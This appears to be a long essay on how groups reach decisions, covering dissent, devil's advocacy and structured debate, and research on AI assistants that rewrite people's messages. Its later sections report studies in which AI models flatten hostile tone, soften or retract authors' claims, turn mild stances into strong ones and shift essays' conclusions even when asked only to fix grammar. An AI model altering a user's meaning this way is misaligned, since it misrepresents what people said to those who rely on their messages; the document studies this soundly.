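The squared error of the group's mean equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Each member's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's mean plus the difference between that mean and the truth. Squaring and averaging the errors gives the variance plus the group's squared error, with no other term, because the members' differences from their mean add up to zero.

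Suppose four colleagues estimate a project's cost in thousands of pounds. The true cost is 100, and they guess 70, 90, 130 and 150. Their mean is 110, so the group's squared error is 10², or 100. The table shows what happens if they all move halfway towards the mean, towards the member who guessed 150, or towards the member who guessed 90.

| Members move halfway to | New estimates | Mean | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
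|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (first guesses) | 70, 90, 130, 150 | 110 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| The mean, 110 | 90, 100, 120, 130 | 110 | 350 | 250 | 100 |
| The member at 150 | 110, 120, 140, 150 | 130 | 1,150 | 250 | 900 |
| The member at 90 | 80, 90, 110, 120 | 100 | 250 | 250 | 0 |

When everyone moves towards the mean, the variance and the average individual error fall by the same amount (750 in this example), so the group's error stays at 100. Members' own guesses are now closer to the truth on average, but the group's guess is no better or worse. People sometimes read the identity as proof that a group needs diverse opinions to be accurate, because the variance is subtracted from the individual error, but it doesn't show that.

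Convergence harms the group's estimate only when it moves the mean away from the truth, as it does when everyone moves towards 150. The variance falls from 1,000 to 250 in all three cases so, as with the panel's ratings of Hall, the narrower spread doesn't show which way the group has moved.

It therefore matters whose views the others move towards when an AI mediates. A mediator that gives everyone the same summary is in much the same position as the central person in Becker and colleagues' experiment. If the summary reflects all four guesses equally, it should do little harm to the average. If it plays down the guess of 90 because that guess is unusual or was put tentatively, the group's estimate will probably end up too high. So softening positions can cause an error even when every member thinks honestly and nobody feels any pressure.

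The narrower spread also hides uncertainty, which the group's squared error doesn't measure. Before the discussion, a manager who saw guesses from 70 to 150 would know that the cost was uncertain and might set some money aside. After the group has moved towards 150, the manager sees guesses from 110 to 150, a range that looks more certain but no longer includes the true cost. Even when the members move towards the mean and the group's error stays the same, the manager sees less reason for caution. A joint statement that gives a single figure removes this warning altogether.

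Full agreement is not a reliable sign of accuracy. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) analysed 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason card task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. By the strictest count, which includes members who never posted, 24 groups reached full agreement, 11 on the right answer and 13 on a wrong one. Groups of language models reached full agreement far more often.

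### When early agreement stops the search

A group that agrees on a wrong answer may still correct it when new evidence arrives. But some agreements prevent that evidence from arriving. If a panel turns down a candidate, for example, it never finds out how well she would have done the job.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, explores this problem with an example of four medical researchers. A new treatment is better than the old one, but they don't know that. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they think is more promising. So only the last two test the new treatment, and by bad luck both get results that count slightly against it.

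All four then share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The four probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below one half, so everybody works on the old treatment, which produces no new evidence about the new one. The group never returns to the better treatment, although nobody has reasoned badly. In this example, the chance of two such unlucky results is 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her own would have lowered her estimate only to 0.56. She would have run another test, which might have revealed the mistake.

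Zollman then ran thousands of computer simulations of larger groups. In some, each researcher saw the results of only two neighbours, while in others everyone saw all the results. The fully connected groups settled on an answer much faster but were more likely to settle on the wrong one, because when a run of results was misleading by chance, it reached everyone at once. In sparsely connected groups, a few people kept testing the better option long enough to win the others back.

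*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that sparse groups are right more often than fully connected ones only in a narrow range of cases. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501, which makes them very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers and a success rate of 0.51 for the new treatment, the advantage of sparse groups was less than two percentage points. At 0.525 and above, there was no difference.

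Larger groups also gained little from talking less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. Sparsely connected groups found it 100% of the time but needed an average of 1,977 rounds. Limiting communication helped noticeably only when the group was small, the options were nearly equal and each round produced little data. Even then, a group could reduce the risk of error by collecting more data before drawing conclusions. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which real communities resemble these models, although they mention two experiments with people that found some evidence of a similar effect.

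Many committees have few members, little data and options that look about equally good, so they may risk settling too early. But the models don't imply that such a committee needs blunter objections. In Zollman's example, the harm came from a negative report that everyone took seriously. If an assistant had toned the report down so much that the optimistic researcher ignored it, she would have kept testing the better treatment. But the same assistant would also have toned down a correct negative report, and she would then have kept testing a treatment that didn't work.

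## Sincere dissent, assigned dissent and structured debate

A group that tends to agree too early can appoint somebody to disagree. In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, to argue against her. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church decided that Hitchens's argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that it made officials examine the evidence more carefully.

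The official's dissent was assigned, while Hitchens's was authentic. Many people hope assigned dissent will make a group think just as hard, without the bad feeling that a real dissenter causes. Nemeth doubted this and tested it.

### The same arguments from a sincere critic and an appointed one

Nemeth published two experiments on the question in 2001. In the first, groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. Each group had to agree on compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant initially favoured less than $150,000, as the researchers had expected from a pretest.

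The participants thought they were reading each other's arguments, but the researchers had written them all in advance. Each participant learned from the first ballot that two of the others agreed with her. In some groups the third agreed as well. In the rest, she argued for high compensation, either because she apparently believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

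Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated people's own from paraphrases of somebody else or the case material, and recorded which side each one favoured. People who had faced an authentic dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of low compensation, their original position. Psychologists call this *bolstering*. Nemeth writes that they seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

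She compares the devil's advocate here with the authentic dissenter, not with the groups in which everybody agreed, so the result doesn't show that appointing a critic is worse than having no dissent.

Perhaps the devil's advocate failed because nobody knew what she really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with groups of four that discussed a management problem over eight rounds, again by computer. The dissenter was an accomplice who typed the same scripted comments in every group. The researchers varied only what the others knew about her:

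| Dissenter | Did the experimenter ask her to argue this side? | What the others knew about her own view |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | No | She believed what she argued |
| Devil's advocate 1 | Yes | She believed what she argued |
| Devil's advocate 2 | Yes | She believed the opposite |
| Devil's advocate 3 | Yes | Nothing |

After the discussion, participants suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter suggested more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates significantly changed the number or quality of solutions.

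The first two rows of the table make the most informative comparison. Both dissenters believed what they typed, the others knew it, and the words were the same, but the benefit disappeared when the experimenter had asked for the argument. Nemeth suggests that a person playing a role doesn't show the courage of someone who stands alone, that the others know she is acting even when her words match her beliefs, and that trying to change her mind is pointless. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz that people rethink an issue because somebody really believes something different, whatever information that person provides. The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right.

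The finding suggests that Ruth's colleagues on the hiring panel may take her objection less seriously if the chair thanks her for "playing devil's advocate", even though she is sincere and has the facts. Software could have the same effect if it presents a member's sincere objection as its own. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes doing this to protect the member from social pressure.

Neither experiment measured whether a group corrected a mistake. The first involved putting a price on pain and suffering, which has no correct answer, and the second counted ideas but didn't measure whether anybody chose the right one. However, a hidden-profile experiment suggests that people's private thoughts affect their decisions. Klocke found that the quality of a group's decision was related to how members individually evaluated the information, not to how the group discussed it.

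The fixed scripts also make the experiments less like a real meeting, where a sincere dissenter and an appointed one would say different things. If an appointed critic did report that the board had suspended Hall's licence, the panel could check the register whatever her motives. Sincerity probably matters most when a group can't check an argument and has to judge how much weight to give it.

No one seems to have directly replicated either experiment, so the comparison between identical arguments comes from one research group. Two German studies have since compared real and assigned dissent in a different way.

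### Real disagreement and a devil's advocate in the same group

For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations and put them in groups of three. In some groups, all three members privately favoured the same option. In others, one member favoured a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy and the rest did not, so the researchers could compare the effects of real and assigned dissent.

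The researchers studied how groups look for further information. Groups tend to seek material that supports the option they already like. The hiring panel, for example, might phone the referees Hall suggested but not the employer he left off his list. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than a devil's advocate did. The researchers found evidence that confidence was an important part of the explanation. Presumably members of a divided group feel less sure and so are more willing to look at evidence against their favourite.

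What a group looks for is closer to error correction than a list of thoughts, because a group that never asks for unwelcome evidence can't learn from it. The participants also had experience making decisions at work, unlike the students in most of this research. But the result covers only what the groups looked for, and a group can ask for the right document and still misjudge it.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, combined real and assigned dissent in the same way to study a later stage, when a group has evidence of its error but isn't acting on it. *Escalation of commitment* is the tendency to persist with a failing course of action or even put more into it. For example, the panel might hire somebody whose first three months go badly, then pay for extra training and a second trial period because nobody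 wants to admit the mistake.

In the experiment, groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that an appointed critic makes criticism part of the procedure, so a real dissenter finds it easier to keep objecting. If so, a chair whose group already has a dissenter should appoint a critic to work alongside her rather than replace her. Escalating less may not always have been the better choice, because a run of bad results doesn't prove that an investment is bad.

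A group could also try to get the benefits of dissent by learning about its own biases. Klocke taught some groups about the tendency to favour facts that everybody knows, and others about the tendency to defend one's first choice. Each lesson included an exercise that let members experience the problem. The trained groups discussed more information and defended their initial preferences less, but they made no better decisions. Real disagreement improved decisions, though only in groups without training. Members of divided groups were more one-sided in the information they passed on, but they evaluated what they heard more fairly.

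### How devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry work

Management researchers have turned assigned dissent into formal procedures. *Dialectical Approach*, a guide to one family of these techniques, describes the basic form of *devil's advocacy*. One person proposes a plan, and an appointed critic studies it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevant material. The critic then writes a report or confronts the plan's author in a meeting that the decision-makers observe. In Roberto's (2001) version for business students, *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)*, half of the group writes the proposal and the other half probes every part of it.

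On the hiring panel, two members might write that Hall has run a hospital pharmacy, impressed everybody at interview and can start in May. The other two would then ask them how they know each claim is true. A member who has to show that Hall can start in May might well check the licensing register.

*Dialectical inquiry* asks more of the critics, who must build a rival plan. Richard Mason introduced it to business planning in 1969, drawing on the philosopher Hegel's idea that thought advances through the clash of opposites. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, describes a later version that James Emshoff and Ian Mitroff developed, which has four steps:

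1. The group examines the original plan and the data behind it, and lists the assumptions that the plan depends on.
2. It reverses those assumptions and looks for a counter-plan that the same data could support.
3. It puts the assumptions behind both plans together and decides which of them it can accept.
4. It builds a final plan on the assumptions that remain.

The two sides debate along the way. Mitroff and Emshoff wanted each side to explain why it saw the situation as it did, rather than try to win, so that the other side would notice its own assumptions.

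Suppose the case for Hall assumes that the pharmacy's main problem is poor management. The opposite assumption might be that the pharmacy is well managed but makes too many clinical errors. Two members would then use the same application forms to argue for the runner-up, who has less management experience but a better clinical record. The panel might hire either candidate, or it might realise that it had never asked what was wrong with the pharmacy.

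A devil's advocate can undermine a group's plan by focusing on its faults, without offering a replacement. Dialectical inquiry always provides an alternative, but two of its critics, Richard Cosier and Charles Schwenk, argued that people given two complete plans may simply pick one and accept its assumptions. They thought a critique was more likely to make people work out their own.

Researchers often compare both procedures with a *consensus* approach, in which members exchange ideas freely, look for common ground and settle on something everyone can accept. This is close to what happens in an ordinary meeting, and it is also what many AI mediators are meant to bring about.

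### Better decisions and less satisfied groups

In 1986, the management researchers David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups analyse a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. Judges rated the consensus groups' recommendations lower than those of the other groups, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found much the same with fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better decisions than consensus did, with no difference between the two. Managers who used either method said they had reconsidered their own assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept their group's decisions. As managers gained experience with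 any of the three approaches, they made better decisions in less time and reacted to the process more favourably, so some of the discontent may have come from unfamiliarity.

A related analysis suggests why consensus did worse. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with that of its individual members. Groups that used either form of structured conflict made significantly better recommendations than their average member, and better ones than their best member. Consensus groups did not significantly outperform their average member, nor did they outperform their best. This suggests that an hour of friendly discussion added little to what a typical member could have done alone.

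These results suggest that user satisfaction can be a misleading measure of an AI mediator, since the consensus groups would have scored higher on it despite making worse decisions. Acceptance still matters, because people have to carry out what a group decides. Roberto recommends consensus for routine decisions, where it is quick and builds commitment, and structured conflict for *ill-structured* ones, where the group first has to work out what the problem is.

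Structured conflict doesn't always leave people less satisfied. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game in place of the written case. Participants were more satisfied with devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry than with consensus and, according to the researchers, found the debates exhilarating. The study was small, with 16 groups of students and 8 of managers divided among four conditions, so each condition had only two groups of managers. Chanin and Simko also found that groups using dialectical inquiry spent more on factories and research. They treat this as a sign of long-term thinking, but it doesn't show that the extra spending was wise.

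They proposed a variant called *dialectical exchange*, which Simko later tested on undergraduates, MBA students and managers. Two subgroups each prepare a plan, then swap plans and argue for the one they receive. In Simko's experiments, this method and ordinary dialectical inquiry performed similarly, and both outperformed consensus. But groups that swapped plans perceived significantly less conflict.

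If that result is right, a group can argue less heatedly without anyone toning down or leaving out an objection. Arguing for a view one doesn't hold would also sometimes be an advantage, because nobody has to defend their own work. Simko helped invent the method he was testing, so someone else needs to confirm the finding.

### Why the studies disagree about which procedure is better

The managers in the 1989 study did equally well with either procedure, but other experiments have favoured devil's advocacy. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or relying on an expert's plan. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an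 experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after Mason's. Experiments tended to favour devil's advocacy, while case studies and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry.

According to Simko, the field researchers didn't compare dialectical inquiry with any other method, so the managers who benefited from it might have benefited just as much from something simpler. Some of the early experiments did make comparisons, but they left out the debate, which Mason and Mitroff regarded as central to the method. In one of these, Cosier and colleagues had 108 business students run an imaginary shop. Students in the "dialectical inquiry" condition received a plan and a counter-plan, those in the "devil's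 advocacy" condition received a plan and a critique, and others received only an expert's plan. The students with the critique made the most profit in all three simulated markets.

Other early experiments used tasks that had little in common with a board's decisions. Cosier and Schwenk asked 96 students to predict a company's price-earnings ratio, a measure of how highly investors value its profits, from three other financial ratios. In such a task, everybody knows the question and which numbers matter.

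Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. It supports devil's advocacy over an expert's plan that nobody challenges, but its evidence is weaker for ill-structured problems, the kind managers most want help with. An unchallenged plan is also easier to beat than a free discussion, in which somebody may object without being told to.

More conflict is not always better. Roberto warns that attempts to increase debate often cause personal friction too, which makes members less committed to the decision. If a group agrees because its members have already worked through the evidence together, an appointed critic may only waste their time.

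### When members know different things

Experiments on these procedures usually give every member the same information. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, point out that better decisions in such experiments may only mean that individuals made better use of what they had read. Someone working alone can benefit from reading a critique of a plan in the same way. These experiments can't show whether a procedure would get Ruth to mention the licence.

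To find out, they put 84 students in Munich into 28 groups of three. Each group made four decisions, such as which flat to rent or which of three applicants to hire as a manager. The first three decisions were hidden profiles. In the fourth, each member's own information already pointed to the best option.

Half of the groups used a variant of dialectical inquiry. Each member argued for one of the three options for three minutes, whatever they thought of it, then moved on to the next until everyone had argued for all three. Without this rotation, a member who knew of a problem with an option but always had to defend it would never have mentioned the problem. The group then had four minutes to talk freely and decide. The other groups had 13 minutes of free discussion.

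Groups with assigned advocates mentioned more of the unshared information than groups in free discussion (44% against 38%), and the gap widened with practice. They also mentioned more of what everybody already knew (76% against 69%), but they did not make significantly better decisions. Across both kinds of group, only 7% of the hidden-profile decisions were correct, and no group found the best option unless a member had preferred it from the start.

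The members' initial preferences explain most of this. In 64 of the 84 hidden-profile decisions, all three members initially favoured the same wrong option. When at least two members agreed at the start, the group chose their option 91% of the time. The amount of unshared information a group discussed did not predict how well it decided. In the airline-pilot experiment, by contrast, groups whose members sincerely backed different wrong candidates chose the right one about a quarter of the time.

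The Munich experiment was small and had only about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement in decisions, so it could have missed a real benefit. Even so, people listened to arguments they knew someone had been told to make but kept their opinions, which fits Nemeth's findings.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, had more success with a murder mystery in which each member holds different clues. They asked one member of some groups to act as devil's advocate by questioning assumptions, probing the others' reasoning and encouraging them to think differently (Roberto, 2012, *Devil's Advocates*). Those groups made better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely, but had more personal friction. The researchers did not watch the discussions, so they don't know which of the advocates' actions helped. They expect the benefit to shrink when members'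 own information points more strongly to the wrong answer.

Two differences between the experiments may explain the results. In the mystery, the right clues can clear a suspect, so once somebody puts them together, the others can hardly disagree. The Munich students had to weigh 45 facts about three options, and one more fact rarely settled the choice. The mystery groups also had a single critic who asked questions, which left the other members free to say what they knew, whereas all the Munich students were busy playing a part.

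The hiring panel is more like the mystery, because one fact rules Hall out. A devil's advocate who knew nothing about the suspension could still ask what might disqualify him, which would give Ruth a chance to speak that she might not have created herself. If she had already objected, the panel would gain more by questioning her than by appointing somebody else to disagree. An appointed critic is most useful when nobody in a group has a real objection or nobody will voice one. There is fairly good evidence that a critic helps such a group more than leaving a plan unexamined does, but mixed evidence that a critic helps more than open discussion.

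How much work the critic does may also matter. Nemeth told Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that writes a memo against each purchase after it has decided to buy. Someone spends several days on the memo, which is long enough to find an objection they come to believe, and then has to answer questions about it. Nemeth, who is critical of devil's advocates, considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a real dissenter. She gives no figures on whether the memos have improved the firm's investments.

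## AI that rewrites members' messages

Ruth has a sincere objection and the facts to support it, so the hiring panel gains most if her message reaches them as she meant it. Experiments on AI assistants that rewrite people's text seem to conflict. In some, people came across as calmer or more neutral, while in another, mild opinions came across as strong.

### What polishing removes

Chen and Chen treat polishing as a communication channel between two people. A sender in some state, such as anger, writes a message, the assistant rewrites it, and a reader guesses the sender's state from the new version. The channel is good if the reader guesses as well as they would have from the original.

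The test used English messages, mostly tweets, online comments and requests. People had already rated these for qualities such as politeness, distress and toxicity (roughly, how hostile or insulting a message is). Four AI models polished the messages, and other AI models acted as readers and estimated the ratings. In one example, the comment "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

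Their measure, *retention*, compares how well the reader's estimates match the human ratings before and after polishing. For toxicity, the correlation between estimates and ratings was 0.83 for the original messages and 0.345 after the model Llama-3.1-8B had polished them, so retention was 0.345 ÷ 0.83, or 42%. Retention was higher for politeness, at 67%. But the reader could still identify a message's topic (98%) and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or neutral (100%).

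The loss grew with the amount of rewriting. For each 10% of a message's words that an assistant changed, retention fell by 9.7 percentage points for toxicity and 7.8 for politeness, but by less than one point for topic, sentiment, irony and empathy. Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% of the words. Qwen3-14B changed the least of the four, at 10%, and kept at least 94% of every signal.

Rewording alone did little damage. Machine-translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the words but preserved 92% of the toxicity signal. Polishing does more damage because it targets particular words. Llama-3.1-8B deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, and intensifiers such as "absolutely" from 65%.

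Polishing removed most of the difference in toxicity between very hostile messages. Up to a certain level of hostility, a message that was one point more toxic than another still read as 0.59 points more toxic after polishing. Above that level, the difference shrank to 0.06 points, so angry and furious messages read almost the same. This loss is mostly the "collapse" that readers can't learn to undo. When the researchers retrained a reader model on polished messages, it recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal. Another AI reader, which they only told about the polishing, recovered 6%.

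Distress may matter more than hostility when a group needs to tell a worry from an emergency. The losses were smaller for distress (86% retention), but Llama-3.1-8B made every message sound more distressed, especially the calm ones. As a result, small and serious worries sounded more alike, even though neither sounded milder.

Polishing can also put the people who use it at a disadvantage. In a simulation where half of the senders polished their messages, the reader tried to identify the most hostile tenth of senders. It found 73% of the hostile senders who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished. If the panel judges urgency partly by tone, it could treat a colleague's unpolished grumble about the interview schedule as more pressing than Ruth's polished warning about the licence.

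These findings concern the softening of tone. Ruth's colleagues would probably still see that her message was about Hall and was negative, although the study didn't check whether the rewrites kept specific facts. A less hostile message also needn't show less conviction, since a calm person can be certain that a decision is wrong. The readers in the study were models with no information about the sender, whereas Ruth's colleagues may know that she never complains without a reason. The four polishers were small models that anyone can download, much weaker than the best current assistants. Chen and Chen note that commercial assistants may behave differently, but they have no evidence that those assistants flatten messages less.

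### What the user asks for

A user can avoid most of this loss by asking only for corrections to grammar, spelling and punctuation. When Chen and Chen did this, the models changed a few per cent of the words and kept nearly all of the toxicity signal. The models kept the least when asked to sound "more professional": 28% with Llama-3.1-8B and 60% with Qwen3-14B. Asking the assistant to keep the writer's exact tone worked with Qwen3-14B, which then changed almost nothing. Llama-3.1-8B still rewrote as much as before, though it kept more of the hostility (64%).

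The request also affects how firmly an assistant states the writer's position. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They listed the claims in each paragraph and had another model check whether the rewrite kept, weakened, narrowed or retracted them. The assistants softened between 3% and 11% of the claims when asked only to polish the paragraph, and between 14% and 33% when asked to make it hold up under peer review or answer a reviewer's likely concerns.

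These figures cover five versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so they are better evidence about current assistants than Chen and Chen's. In a test of 12 models, GPT-6-astra, the newest GPT model in the study, retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while none of the others retracted more than 1%.

Two PhD students compared GPT-6-astra's rewrites with the full papers and found that most of its retractions corrected overstated claims or explanations. But a careful reader would have learned nothing new from most of the qualifications it added.

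Ruth might get either kind of change if she asked an assistant to make her message impossible to criticise. If she knows about the suspension only from a friend's email, "The board suspended his licence" claims more than she knows, and "I have heard that the board suspended his licence, and we should check the register today" would be better. This softening could even save the panel from wrongly rejecting a good candidate. But if she has seen the register herself, adding "this does not by itself establish that Hall is unsuitable" only gives her colleagues a reason to move on.

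An assistant may also misjudge which messages work if it learns from other AI systems' scores. In Liao and colleagues' study, AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns, and the scores fell when the researchers removed the added qualifications. In a small test, human readers found the same rewrites harder to follow and thought the authors sounded less certain.

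Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, found a similar preference with workplace emails. In their game, players handle awkward personnel problems by email, such as refusing a new employee a private office, and GPT-4o judges whether each email succeeds. AI rewrites made people's emails more formal and more empathetic, and the rewritten emails often succeeded more than emails written by people or AI models alone. The game didn't test whether GPT-4o judges emails as the employee would, so the advantage may not hold with real recipients. Nguyen and colleagues add that a blunt email is sometimes necessary, for example when a customer can't get a bureaucratic company to listen. One model they tested failed to write such emails until they gave it examples.

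### When mild positions come back strong

*Stance Drift*, by Liu and colleagues, tested more directly whether a model's writing shifts a position, and mostly found the opposite of softening. The researchers gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and a stance from their five-point scale. The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that stance. A second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the assigned stance, then read the argument and chose the stance it expressed.

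They repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions and recorded the results in a five-by-five *transition matrix*. Each row is a stance the first copy received, each column is a stance the second chose, and each cell gives the probability of going from one to the other. A perfect system would have a probability of 1 in each of the five diagonal cells, where the two stances match. The *stance preservation rate* is the average of those five cells across all the propositions. Random guessing would score 0.2.

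GPT-4.1 scored highest of the nine models with the standard instructions, at 0.686. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 preserved each stance, first with those instructions and then when the researchers also told it to check its work as an impartial reviewer would and let it reason for longer.

| Stance the model received | Preserved, standard instructions | Preserved, with checking and more reasoning |
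|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 60.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 66.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 91.8% |
| Average (stance preservation rate) | 59.3% | 77.5% |

GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong stances but usually failed to preserve mild ones. With the standard instructions, it rewrote about 82% of mild arguments as strong ones on the same side, and made fewer than 1% of strong arguments milder. This kind of change was the most common error in seven of the nine models. In the other two, the most common error was a complete reversal, from agreement to disagreement or vice versa.

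So we can't assume that AI always makes disagreement milder. Exaggerating a minor objection can also hide a serious one, for example if a colleague's small doubt about Hall's references reaches the panel sounding as strong as Ruth's warning.

But the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen to a message that Ruth wrote herself, because the sender in the experiment writes nothing. A model told only to "disagree" has to invent the reasons, and 100 words of one-sided reasons may sound strong simply because they contain no doubts. Ruth's own draft would contain her reasons and any reservations she had.

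Some of the exaggeration also came from the AI reader. Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the model had written from the position "disagree", the majority of these readers never chose "disagree strongly", but the AI reader consistently did. So on this topic, the AI reader misread text that was mild enough. This misreading would matter if Ruth's colleagues had an assistant summarise their messages, but not if they read hers themselves.

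The same check found a much worse error in the writing. When the model had to "agree" that people should abandon AI, the human readers took all 20 of its arguments as disagreement. The check covered only one proposition, an unusual one for an AI to argue, so it doesn't show how often either problem occurs.

### Essays that became neutral

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to an AI model to use however they liked. About half of the 55 used it little or only for information and advice, and their essays resembled those of people without AI. The rest had it write much of their essay, and the share of these essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without AI.

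People chose how heavily to use the AI, so this evidence of softened positions may be weaker than it looks. Those with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. The researchers also compared groups of essays, not each essay with its author's opinion.

In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had three AI models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using an expert's comments. The essays were from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their own essays that year using the same comments, and their changes were small and varied. The models made larger changes that all shifted the essays' meaning in a similar direction, which the researchers describe as towards supporting self-driving cars.

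This happened even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or better grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for the technology. A grammar edit changed the first part to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the opposite, and removed the word "perhaps". The researchers give such examples but don't count how many essays changed conclusion.

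Rewriting messages is especially risky for a group when every member's AI assistant pushes towards the same view. Random changes would partly cancel out, but changes in the same direction may make members see agreement that came from the software.

The edits also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and often turned personal experience into general statements. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found a similar change in personal stories, where AI rewriting replaced explicit reasoning with more abstract interpretation. Ruth's "I looked him up in the register on Tuesday" could become "there are concerns about his registration status". The second version sounds more professional, but it omits how she knows and how the panel could check.

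### Why the results differ

The studies gave the AI different starting material and different tasks:

| Study | What the AI started with | What it had to do | What the study tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Chen | A person's message | Polish it | Tone |
| Liao and colleagues | A paragraph from a paper | Polish it, or prepare it for review | Position |
| Liu and colleagues | One of five stances | Write an argument for it | Position |
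| Abdulhai and colleagues, first experiment | A question and the user's requests | Help with an essay | Position |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, second experiment | A finished essay | Revise it | Position and style |

An AI asked to argue for a stance has no reason to mention the other side, so it tends to exaggerate. An AI asked an open question, such as whether money leads to happiness, can easily give a balanced answer, especially if the user hasn't said what they think. An AI asked to prepare a text for criticism adds qualifications. The same assistant could therefore strengthen one message and weaken another. These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them by giving one assistant the same opinions with each of these three tasks.

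Ruth is therefore safer writing her own draft and asking only for grammar corrections than telling an assistant to "write something saying I'm against Hall". The student's essay shows that even asking only for grammar corrections isn't completely safe.

AI models did most of the judging in these studies, which also weakens the evidence on position. Liu and colleagues' check with human readers shows that an AI can misjudge how strong an argument sounds to people. None of the studies had a group read the rewritten messages and make a decision, so none measured whether rewriting leads groups to make more mistakes.

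### Whether anyone notices the change

People may accept an AI's version even when it doesn't sound like them. In Abdulhai and colleagues' first experiment, heavy users of the AI said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote without it.

Colleagues may also respond differently to a message if they suspect that AI helped write it. Chen and Chen cite research in which people judged a conversation partner more harshly if they suspected the partner of using AI-suggested replies. Lee and Lee report that people gave an objection less weight when it seemed to come from the AI. If Ruth's message reads like every other AI-written message, the panel may wonder whether she really feels strongly about Hall.

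### What a kinder message can achieve

Softening tone may still be worthwhile if it keeps a disagreement from turning into relationship conflict. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this idea. The experiment, run in October 2022, had 1,574 Americans talk online in pairs that disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, GPT-3, a much older model than today's, suggested ways for one person to reword their messages. The suggestions restated the partner's point, acknowledged the partner's right to a different view or made the message more polite. Users could send, edit or ignore each suggestion, and they accepted about two-thirds of them.

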